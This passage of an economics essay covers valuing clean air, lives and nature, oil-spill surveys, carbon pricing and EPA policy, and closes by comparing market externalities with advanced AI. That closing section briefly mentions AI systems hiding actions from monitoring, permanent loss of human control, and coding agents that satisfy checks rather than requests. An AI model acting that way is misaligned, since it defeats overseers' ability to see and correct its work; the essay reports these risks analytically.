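If two houses differ only in the air outside, the difference in price shows what buyers will pay for cleaner air. But dirty neighbourhoods also differ from clean ones in other ways, such as being closer to jobs. To avoid this problem, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone in 2005 compared counties that faced strict rules under the American Clean Air Act with counties that faced lenient ones. In the 1970s, air quality improved more and house prices rose more in the strict counties. They estimated that a 1% fall in particles raised house prices by 0.2 to 0.35%, and that homes in the strict counties gained about $45 billion in total value. As with the river clean-ups, though, house prices leave out any harm that buyers don't know about.

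Economists can estimate the value of a park or lake from what visitors spend to get there. Suppose entry to a lake is free. People whose journey costs $10 make four trips a year, those whose journey costs $30 make two, and nobody comes if it costs $50. If these people are otherwise alike, the nearby visitors would still have come at a higher cost, but less often. The amount visitors would have paid beyond their actual travel costs adds up to $80 a year for each nearby visitor and $20 for each distant one. This method leaves out the lake's value to people who never go there but are glad it exists.

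### The value of a statistical life

Most of the estimated benefit of cleaner air comes from preventing early deaths. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that it is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction, not the value of a human life. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not agree to die for $10 million.

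Many estimates come from wages. If miners face an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more than similar workers in safe jobs, the implied value is again $10 million. However, dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, and workers may misjudge the danger. The people who take these jobs may also mind risk less than most, in which case their wages understate what others would pay for safety.

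For years the EPA valued a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, based on 21 studies of wages and five surveys. The evidence has since grown, and Hubbell and Krupnick cite a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that covered 277 studies in 49 countries.

Richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk, but American agencies generally apply one average value to everybody. In 2003 the EPA published an alternative analysis that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. After protests, the agency's head said it would not use the lower figure in its decisions.

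### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Fishermen could show what they had lost in sales. Many Americans who would never visit the sound were also upset about the dead otters and seabirds, but house prices and travel costs couldn't measure their loss. The economist John Krutilla had argued in 1967 that people can value a wilderness they never see. Economists now call this passive use value. To measure it, researchers ask people what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation.

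The State of Alaska hired a team that included the economist Richard Carson. In 1991 interviewers questioned 1,043 people across the United States in their homes, using maps and photographs. They described a programme of escort ships that would prevent a second spill of this kind over the next ten years, and asked each person whether they would vote for it if it meant a one-time tax on their household. The amount varied at random from $10 to $120. About two-thirds of those asked to pay $10 said yes, compared with about a third of those asked to pay $120.

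The median household would pay $31, which came to $2.8 billion across about 91 million households. The median shows what a majority would vote for, but the total value depends on the mean. A cautious estimate of the mean, about $54, gives $4.9 billion. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments in 1991 for about $1 billion, in addition to what it spent on the clean-up.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, then asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable. In 1993 the panel concluded that good ones could give courts a starting point for setting damages, including lost passive use value. Its rules for a good survey included these:

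- Interview a random sample of people, preferably face to face.
- Ask how they would vote on a specific programme at a specific price.
- Ask what they would pay to prevent future harm, not what compensation they would demand.
- Remind them of their budget and of similar places that remain unharmed.
- Let them decline to vote, and check that they understood the question.
- When in doubt, choose the design that gives the lower value.

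The panel also said that a survey would be unreliable if people's answers did not respond adequately to the amount of damage.

### The Deepwater Horizon study

In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 134 million gallons of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Bishop and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017 on a survey about the damage. Interviewers asked more than 3,600 adults in person whether they would vote for a one-time tax to prevent another such spill.

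Some people heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, young fish and young sea turtles. Households would pay an average of at least $136 to prevent the smaller set of injuries and $153 to prevent the larger one. At $153 for each of about 113 million households, the total was $17.2 billion.

BP had settled with the governments in 2016 for about $20.8 billion. Up to $8.8 billion was for natural resources, and the governments justified that amount mainly by the cost of restoring habitats, not by the survey. In both spills, the company paid for some of the damage to nature, but the payment did not depend directly on what people said they would pay.

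### Doubts about the answers

Exxon also paid for research, much of it critical of contingent valuation. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Georgia what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If these answers measured the value of birds, saving 198,000 more would be worth only $8 per household. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that people in such surveys are buying the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, in which case the number of birds would hardly affect their answers.

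The bird study also has weaknesses. Shoppers filled in the questionnaires at a mall, and the researchers told them that the birds at risk made up much less than 1% of the population in one version and about 2% in another, which may have seemed equally small. Most later surveys that varied the size of the benefit found that people would pay more for a larger one. But the increase also has to be large enough to be believable. Adding the dolphins, corals, fish and turtles to the Deepwater Horizon survey raised the average amount people would pay by only an eighth. That could be reasonable if people mainly wanted to prevent the spill itself, but we can't tell from the survey whether they did.

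Another objection is that respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet pooled experiments that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. A 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of only 1.35, though a few studies found much larger ratios.

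Valuations also depend heavily on whether people are asked what they would pay to get something or what they would accept to give it up. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. For goods that aren't bought in shops, the ratio was about ten. At that ratio, Alaska's $2.8 billion estimate would have become $28 billion. The endowment effect explains part of the gap. Another part may be rational, because money can replace a lost mug but not Prince William Sound. The NOAA panel chose to ask what people would pay, which gives lower values, although a public that already owned a clean coast could argue that the right measure was the compensation they would accept for losing it.

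### Is some number better than none?

Jerry Hausman, an economist who had edited a book of the Exxon-funded research, returned to these objections in 2012. His article said contingent valuation had gone "from dubious to hopeless". He argued that, despite two decades of research, respondents still overstated what they would pay, still gave different amounts for what they would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up, and still changed their answers too little when the scale of the good changed. He preferred no number to one from such a survey, and would leave the decision to legislators and regulators advised by experts.

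Carson replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He argued that people have a reason to answer truthfully if they believe the survey may affect policy and that they would really have to pay. He and his colleagues had earlier collected 616 comparisons between survey values and estimates from people's behaviour, and the survey values were about 11% lower on average. This is good evidence against the claim that surveys always exaggerate. But behaviour can be used to check surveys only about things like fishing trips, and surveys matter most for passive use value.

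In the same issue, Catherine Kling, Daniel Phaneuf and Jinhua Zhao were more cautious than Carson. They reviewed tests of the method and concluded that a carefully constructed number is now likely to be more useful than none in most cases. They also noted that people behave inconsistently in real markets, so some odd survey answers may reflect human psychology more than a fault in the method.

In the factory example, the best level of smoke, 50 units, gives a net benefit of 2,500, and ignoring the damage gives zero. If a regulator relies on a survey that overstates the damage threefold, emissions fall to 25 units, but the net benefit is still 1,875. If the smoke does only a tenth as much damage, however, ignoring the damage gives 4,500 and the threefold overestimate gives about 4,440. A poor estimate is therefore much better than none when the harm is large, but can be slightly worse when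 the harm is small. Hausman could fairly reply that legislators without a survey needn't treat the harm as zero.

### Values that people refuse to price

Some philosophers object to asking what people would pay for nature. Mark Sagoff argues in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that people hold views about nature as citizens, not only as consumers. A juror who thinks a defendant is innocent should give reasons, and it would be absurd to ask what she would pay for an acquittal. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value different things in different ways, and that treating a friendship or a wild place as a commodity misunderstands why it matters. Some survey respondents seem to agree, since they refuse to name a price for a species they care about a great deal. What people would pay also depends on their income, so a rich person's wishes count for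 more.

The usual reply is that decisions imply prices anyway. A council that refuses to spend $1 million on a crash barrier expected to save one life has in effect valued that life at less than $1 million. And if officials approve whichever option has the largest total dollar value, anything without a dollar value counts as zero.

This reply holds only when officials compare totals. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protected species without putting a price on them. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped work on the almost completed Tellico Dam in Tennessee, after more than $100 million of construction, because the dam threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam the following year. A legal right can therefore protect an unpriced good more strongly than a price would, but legislators may withdraw the right when it becomes expensive.

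### The EPA stops using dollars

A regulator can also stop putting a dollar value on a good. For decades the EPA put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its air rules would prevent. In January 2026 it stopped doing this for fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary* (2026), which accompanied a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, and the same document describes their effect on health as an externality.

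The EPA cited uncertainty as its reason, writing that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly criticised a shortcut that assigns one average value to every ton of pollution, although a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than one released in a desert. It also questioned estimates of harm from air that already meets national standards. It would still count tons of emissions, and Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that it promised to resume using dollar values once updated models met "rigorous" standards.

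The EPA still put the costs in dollars. It estimated that stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million over the period to 2032, and that looser limits on others would save operators between $53 million and $106 million, because the more efficient turbines burn less fuel. The net effect would be to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons a year by 2032. The draft the EPA published under President Biden would have cut them by almost 2,700 tons, according to E&E News' *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*. The final analysis gives a dollar figure for what the looser limits save, but none for the health benefits that the country gives up.

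An EPA spokeswoman said the agency was still considering and valuing human health, according to Newsday. Lee Zeldin, the head of the agency, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. That is hard to reconcile with the turbine analysis, which describes the diseases but doesn't estimate how many people would fall ill or die. Slate's opinion article *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026) reported in August that the EPA had since taken the same approach to other pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, and in rules on vehicles and power stations.

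Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly approved its methods. Those panels also found that the evidence supports counting harm from fine particles below the national standard, because it shows no level below which the harm stops. Costs are uncertain too, but the EPA did not stop estimating them. Hubbell once led the EPA team that developed its software for valuing cleaner air, so he is partly defending his own work, but readers can easily check the point about costs in the turbine analysis.

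Uncertainty justifies publishing a range, and sometimes the range is enough to make a decision. In 2024 the EPA estimated that a tighter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion. It put the health benefits at as much as $77 for every dollar spent. Even if that $77 figure were ten times too high, the benefits would still be nearly eight times the costs.

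The legal effect may be smaller than the protests suggested. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the Clean Air Act generally doesn't require the EPA to weigh costs against benefits in dollars, and that in 1973 a federal appeals court said so about new industrial sources. In *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* (Samantaroy, 2026), the air pollution researcher Michael Brauer said he wasn't yet convinced the change would make a big difference. He thought it might even make weaker rules harder for the EPA to defend in court, since judges may ask about benefits the agency hasn't estimated. But presidents of both parties have required dollar comparisons for major rules, and officials can relax a rule more easily if only its costs have a dollar value.

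Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the change in accounting. In June the Washington court unanimously refused to strike down the 2024 standard for fine particles, Daly (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*. The EPA had wanted to abandon the standard, partly because its previous leaders had not considered the cost to businesses. Kentucky, 24 other states and business groups had challenged the standard, and opponents have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to Shapiro and Burrus in *Amicus Brief*.

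## Climate change and the spread of carbon pricing

Climate change is the largest case of markets using up an unpriced good, and the outcome is still undecided. Russell had this case in mind when he compared the fossil fuel industry to an AI system. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat near the Earth's surface. The gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Ohio does as much harm as a tonne emitted in Shanghai. A large share of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

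Smoke, lead and overfishing were each hard to correct for one or two reasons, and climate change combines nearly all of those reasons. London could clear its own air, but a country that cuts its carbon emissions shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $200 of damage worldwide and costs $50 to avoid. The world gains four times what it spends, but a country that suffers 2% of the damage pays $50 to save itself $4. A few companies made nearly all CFCs, whereas almost everybody burns fossil fuels or buys things made with them. Much of the harm will also come after today's voters are dead, and the people who will suffer it can't yet vote, sue or negotiate.

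Carbon dioxide is easier to deal with than smoke in one respect. The amount a fuel releases depends almost entirely on how much carbon it contains, so a government can tax the fuel when a company sells it instead of inspecting every chimney.

### From a first estimate to a price

| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C | about 295 |
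| 1958 | Charles David Keeling begins continuous measurements on Mauna Loa, Hawaii | 315 |
| 1965 | President Johnson's science advisers warn that the warming could be harmful | 320 |
| 1988 | The NASA scientist James Hansen tells the US Senate that warming has begun, and the United Nations sets up a panel of experts, the IPCC | 352 |
| 1990 | Finland introduces the first carbon tax | 354 |
| 2005 | The European Union opens its market in emission permits | 380 |
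| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | 401 |
| 2021 | China opens a national market | 416 |
| 2026 | The World Bank counts 87 carbon pricing policies | about 430 |

If we count from the first warning, the American advisers' report, the delay before Finland's tax was 25 years, which is shorter than the table suggests. The tax began at less than $2 a tonne. Arrhenius's estimate came earlier but was not a warning, because he expected the doubling to take thousands of years and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

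The air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, and roughly half of the rise since then has happened after 1988. Ignorance of the risk can't explain this second half. Some of the companies involved knew about the warming before 1988. Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had forecast it accurately from the late 1970s, while the company stressed doubts in public.

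### The damage from one tonne

To set a Pigouvian tax on carbon dioxide, a government needs the social cost of carbon, the total damage in money from emitting one more tonne. Economists estimate it by running a model of the world twice, once with some extra emissions and once without, and comparing the damage. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe four steps:

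1. Project population and economic growth, and from these the path of emissions.
2. Use a climate model to turn emissions into temperatures and sea levels.
3. Estimate the resulting damage in money.
4. Discount future damage to get a value today.

A discount rate of 2% means $102 of damage next year counts the same as $100 now. Over a century, small differences in the rate have a very large effect on how much a loss counts. The second column of the table below shows this for a single loss, and the others give Rennert and colleagues' results in 2020 dollars. They ran their model 10,000 times with different assumptions about growth, climate and damage, so each average comes with a range.

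| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | Average social cost of carbon | Range covering 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $23 | $308 | $94–626 |
| 2% | $14 | $185 | $44–413 |
| 2.5% | $8 | $118 | $23–280 |
| 3% | $5 | $80 | $12–197 |

Economists often write the discount rate as r = ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The term ρ is how much less we count wellbeing for each year it lies in the future. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1% because he saw no ethical reason to care less about people born later. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his rate was 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his climate models, objected that this was far below what investors earn. His own choices gave about 5.5%. Damage of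 $100 a century from now is worth $25 today at Stern's rate and less than 50 cents at Nordhaus's.

Interest rates can't fully settle which discount rate to use. They reflect how savers weigh their own future against their present, but people who will be born in 2100 have no part in setting them. Rennert and colleagues prefer 2%, partly because interest rates had fallen over several decades and partly because 2% is close to the typical answer in a survey of economists.

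The choice of discount rate accounts for more than half of the estimate of $185 a tonne. Nordhaus's 2016 model gives $44. Newer projections of growth and climate, with a discount rate of 3%, raise this to $59, and newer estimates of damage raise it to $80. Lowering the rate to 2% adds the remaining $105.

Of the $185, deaths from heat and cold contribute $90, harm to farming $84, extra energy use $9 and rising seas $2. The farming figure could be anywhere from a gain of $23 to a loss of $263, because carbon dioxide also helps some crops grow. The estimate for rising seas is low partly because the model assumes people will adapt in the best possible way.

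The model covers only these four kinds of damage, so it leaves out wars, lost species and much else. It also values a death in proportion to the average income of the country where it occurs, so a death in Chad counts for much less than one in Canada. A tax based on this figure would price carbon dioxide but still leave out some of what people value.

### Estimates above $1,000

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) estimate the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a tonne. Most earlier studies compared a country's economy in hot and cool years, after removing anything that affected all countries at once. But droughts and storms depend on ocean temperatures as well as local weather, so this method removes much of their effect. Bilal and Känzig instead use natural changes in global temperature, caused by things like volcanoes and El Niño, a periodic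 warming of the Pacific.

One study estimates that a temporary shock of 1°C lowers world output per person by up to 14%, with the largest loss after six years. If the warming were permanent, the loss would be over 20%, compared with 1 to 3% in earlier studies. Repeating the calculation with local temperatures lowers the social cost of carbon to $149 per ton, so the difference comes mainly from using global rather than local temperatures.

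The higher figure warrants caution. Every country shares the same global temperature, so data from 173 countries since 1960 provide only about sixty annual observations of it. Global temperature also varies by only a fraction of a degree from year to year, so Bilal and Känzig have to assume that a lasting change of several degrees has proportionate effects. Extreme weather explains about half of the loss they find, and the cause of the rest is unclear. However, they get similar results from data going back to 1860, and from data that exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

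Bilal and Känzig's 95% confidence interval for the social cost of carbon runs from $399 to $2,015. In earlier drafts, they estimated it at $1,056, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), and then at $1,367. The second draft also estimated that each degree of warming reduces output by 12%. Their estimate of that loss has since grown by more than half, while their estimate of the social cost of carbon has fallen slightly.

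A widely cited *Nature* article on climate damage was retracted in December 2025 after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had greatly inflated its projected losses. In 2024, Frances Moore and colleagues combined the published literature with a survey of experts and estimated an average social cost of carbon of $283 per ton of carbon dioxide.

The dispute affects whether a country should act alone. Bilal and Känzig estimate that cutting a tonne of emissions costs $80 on average. If each tonne does $149 of damage worldwide, a country gains from acting alone only if it suffers more than 54% of that damage, which no country does. If each tonne does $1,200 of damage, a 7% share would be enough, and they conclude that the United States would gain. Climate change would then look more like ozone depletion, which the United States also had reason to address by itself.

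The EPA adopted a central figure of $190 for the social cost of carbon in 2023, but the American government has since moved in the other direction. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that set the official estimates, and his administration later told agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless the law requires it.

### What emitters actually pay

Carbon pricing has spread quickly. The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, covering just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Governments raised more than $107 billion from them in 2025. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne. Twidale (2026) reports that the average was $10 in 2016, and lists India, Japan, Vietnam, Serbia and Mauritania among the countries with new systems.

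The $21 average covers only emissions that have a price. *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* (2025), by Climate Focus, a consultancy that worked on the previous edition of the World Bank's report, describes it as the average for "implemented instruments". If this average weights each price by the emissions it applies to, and we count the other 71% of emissions at zero, the average over all emissions is about $6.

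Emitters pay less than that. *Global carbon accounts 2025* (Cayol, Cárdenas Monar et al., 2025) calculates that a price of $50 on every tonne would raise $2.6 trillion, which implies about 52 billion tonnes of emissions. Dividing the $107 billion by those emissions gives about $2 a tonne.

| Measure | Dollars per tonne | Share of the $185 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average price where there is one | 21 | 11% |
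| The same, spread over all emissions | 6 | 3% |
| Money raised, spread over all emissions | 2 | 1% |

With Rennert and colleagues' lowest average, $80, the middle row would still be only 8%. These comparisons leave out petrol taxes, which also discourage emissions, and fossil fuel subsidies, which encourage them.

Free permits explain much of the gap between $6 and $2. Cayol and colleagues report that China gives away all the permits in its carbon market, the largest in the world. Firms can sell the permits they don't use, so the $2 understates their incentive to cut emissions. But about 70% of the emissions in trading systems are now in systems that set a target for emissions per unit of output instead of a fixed cap, according to the OECD's *Carbon pricing mechanisms are evolving to meet a broader range of policy* (2025).

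Suppose a mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and gets 1.8 free permits for each tonne of steel it makes. At $10 a permit, it pays $2 per tonne of steel instead of $20. Its steel therefore costs buyers hardly more than it did before carbon pricing, so they have little reason to use less.

Free permits also make official carbon prices a poor guide to how much stricter one country's policy is than another's. The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026) finds that official European and Chinese carbon prices for steel differ by $75 a tonne, but what mills pay differs by only about $35.

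Prices are also well below what climate targets require. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2024* (2024) puts the price needed by 2030 to keep warming well below 2°C at $63 to $127 a tonne. If the average price on the emissions that have one keeps doubling about every ten years, it will reach $63 in about 2042.

### How much carbon prices have cut emissions

In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. Most of these studies compared emissions under a carbon price with those of similar emitters that didn't face one, or with projections from earlier trends. Emissions fell by between 5% and 21%, depending on the scheme, or by 4% to 15% after a correction for journals' preference for striking results. A 2021 review by Jessica Green found that most schemes cut emissions by between zero and 2% a year. Her figures are annual,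 and a cut of 2% a year adds up to 13% after seven years, so the two reviews are fairly close.

Carbon prices can reduce emissions even when they are low. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the European carbon market cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, nearly 4% of the European Union's total, although permits were cheap for most of that time. They suggest that firms cut emissions because they expected stricter rules later. If so, the effect of a carbon price depends partly on whether firms believe it will last.

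These studies are good evidence that carbon prices reduce emissions, but they can't show what a price of $185 would do, because few emitters have faced one. The total effect so far is also small. If all emissions that now have a price fell by 15%, global emissions would fall by about 4%.

Cooperation between governments could increase the effect. The Global Climate Policy Project modelled a shared minimum carbon price for steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser in the European Union and the 17 countries that endorsed a declaration on carbon markets in 2025. In the simulation, emissions fell by about 570 million tonnes a year, roughly fifteen times as much as under current policies, while steel prices in those countries rose by no more than 1.4%. Nobody has signed such an agreement, and it would cut global emissions by only about 1%.

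### Cheaper solar power

Solar power may have done as much as carbon prices to improve the outlook, and subsidies started its growth. In 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar electricity to the grid. Manufacturers built larger factories to meet the demand, first in Germany and Japan and then mostly in China, which supported its own firms generously. The price of panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency.

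German households paid for an external benefit, because their purchases of expensive panels helped make panels cheap for the rest of the world. Cheap panels help with the problem of the country that pays $50 to save itself $4, because a government in Pakistan or Chile doesn't have to care about the climate to prefer the cheapest electricity. Subsidies are also easier to pass than taxes, as Olson's theory would predict, since solar manufacturers know exactly what they gain, while each taxpayer loses very little.

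But cheap solar power doesn't give anyone a reason to use less energy, and it does little to cut emissions from cement or aviation. Where demand is growing fast, it may also add to coal power instead of replacing it. In 2024, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and found only 63 large falls in emissions that they could link to policy. Most of these followed a combination of measures, such as a tax with a subsidy or a ban.

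### Canada's fuel charge

Governments can also withdraw a carbon price. Australia introduced one in 2012 and abolished it two years later. Canada's federal charge on fuel began in 2019 and had reached 80 Canadian dollars a tonne by 2024. The government returned most of the money to households as rebates, and poorer families generally received more than they paid in higher fuel prices. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found in 2022 that the rebates had done little to increase support for the charge and that many Canadians underestimated how much they received.

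The opposition Conservatives promised to "axe the tax". In March 2025 Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, set the charge to zero from 1 April, weeks before he won an election. Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters. The world's revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% in 2025, largely because of this decision to end the charge, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

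Drivers saw the charge every time they filled the tank, while the benefit, slightly less warming, would come decades later. The price on industry is less visible to voters, which may explain why it survived. By contrast, *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions and Hits Record $107 Billion* reports that other countries raised their carbon taxes in 2026, Singapore by 80% and South Africa by 31%.

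### The American endangerment finding

The United States has never had a national carbon price and has relied on regulation instead. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for most federal climate rules.

The EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, along with all federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk expects the repeal to make it harder to regulate other sources of greenhouse gases. The EPA argued that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and that even ending all greenhouse gas emissions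 from American vehicles would barely change the world's temperature.

That second argument would excuse almost any emitter. Each of Gordon's fishermen could truthfully say that his boat made little difference to the stock. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it said that agencies don't usually solve massive problems all at once. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) adds that the Court has since struck down some of the EPA's methods of cutting greenhouse gases but has never shown interest in removing the finding itself.

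States, health and environmental groups, and some industry groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports that the environmental groups asked the court to wait 90 days before planning the case so that the EPA could reconsider. They said the agency had relied on modelling the public had no chance to comment on. By June the court was still scheduling written arguments. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) reports that analysts think the case will almost certainly reach the Supreme Court, whose membership has changed a great deal since 2007. If the Court accepts the EPA's reading of the law, a later president could not restore the rules without a new act of Congress.

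Congress has also cut subsidies, voting in July 2025 to end tax credits for new wind and solar projects years earlier than planned. But it can't reverse the fall in solar panel prices that early German subsidies helped bring about, and those lower prices are still reducing emissions in countries that have no climate policy.

### Where temperatures are heading

The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100. If governments also did everything they had pledged, warming would be 2.3 to 2.5°C. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the projections were 3 to 3.5°C. Policy and cheaper technology have therefore probably prevented some warming, though some of the recent fall in projections comes from changes in method. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C,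 and preferably to 1.5°C. The world's average temperature in 2024 was already about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, although a single hot year doesn't mean the long-term average has passed 1.5°C.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that warming depends more on the total people have ever emitted than on any one year's emissions. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. People emitted roughly 42 billion tonnes in 2025, so another decade at that rate would add almost 0.2°C. Halving emissions would halve the speed of warming, but temperatures would keep rising until emissions fell close to zero. Temperatures would then stay high for centuries unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air.

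## How far the market record carries over to advanced AI

The histories of smoke, lead and cod are a guide to AI only if AI systems share the features of markets that made those harms grow and allowed people to correct them. Markets and AI systems can both optimize a proxy that leaves out something people value, but they may differ in how fast they do damage, whether anyone can undo it, and who can stop them.

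### Speed and permanence

After the first warnings, it took 13 years to limit CFCs and 48 to limit lead in petrol. Such delays do more damage when the harm grows faster. A harm that doubles every twenty years grows by about 40% during a ten-year delay, while one that doubles every year grows roughly a thousandfold.

Automated systems can do damage much faster than factories. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to whole societies, gives the example of the "flash crash" of 2010. Share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted in ways nobody had planned and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes.

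People were able to reverse that damage, and correction can also be fast. A developer can shut down a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, whereas Britain had to replace millions of fireplaces. Speed also matters less when safeguards such as automatic trading halts are already in place, but American regulators introduced halts for individual shares only after the flash crash.

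Some damage from AI is also easier to undo than pollution like that in Martinique's soil, because a developer can replace a faulty model with an earlier version. But a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If an AI system helped someone release a deadly virus, switching it off afterwards wouldn't undo the deaths. The worst case that AI researchers discuss is a permanent loss of human control. The market record can't show how likely people would be to correct that, because in all of its cases people were still in charge and could act.

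The first known harms from a technology may not show how serious later ones will be. In 1925, the only known victims of tetraethyl lead were workers who had handled it in concentrated form, and the harm to the wider public from leaded petrol was recognized only later. Sceptics can fairly say that the AI accidents known so far look repairable, but later ones may not be.

### Influence and thoroughness

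The planters of Martinique won an exemption from the chlordecone ban, and the lead industry paid for most of the research on lead. An advanced AI system might influence its overseers more directly, by hiding what it does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two groups of safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The weakness isn't evidence that any agent did so. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

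AI systems also lack some of the advantages that polluters had. A planter could vote, own land and hire a lawyer, while an AI system has no legal rights and must work through people or through access it isn't supposed to have. The companies that build AI can lobby like any others, and may not always seek weaker rules. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out.

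AI systems may also optimize more thoroughly than firms do. In the output-and-air example, the optimizer used up the last of the clean air for a tiny gain in output. Human managers seldom go that far for so little, because they get tired, feel ashamed or receive complaints, but an AI agent may have none of these limits.

But competition can push a goal to its limit even when individual managers wouldn't. If one skipper spares the young cod, another catches them. Like those managers, today's AI agents don't seem to pursue one number to its limit. They behave more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, who rushes the job because only finishing on time earns a bonus. One study of coding agents cited in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* is subtitled "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested". This neglect does harm, but far less than using up an unpriced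 good such as clean air would.

### Many AI systems and fewer people

Markets have always depended on people. A mill needs workers, who can strike, and customers, who can shop elsewhere, and both can vote. Much of the correction in the market record came from this dependence. Parliament funded London's sewers when its own members couldn't escape the smell.

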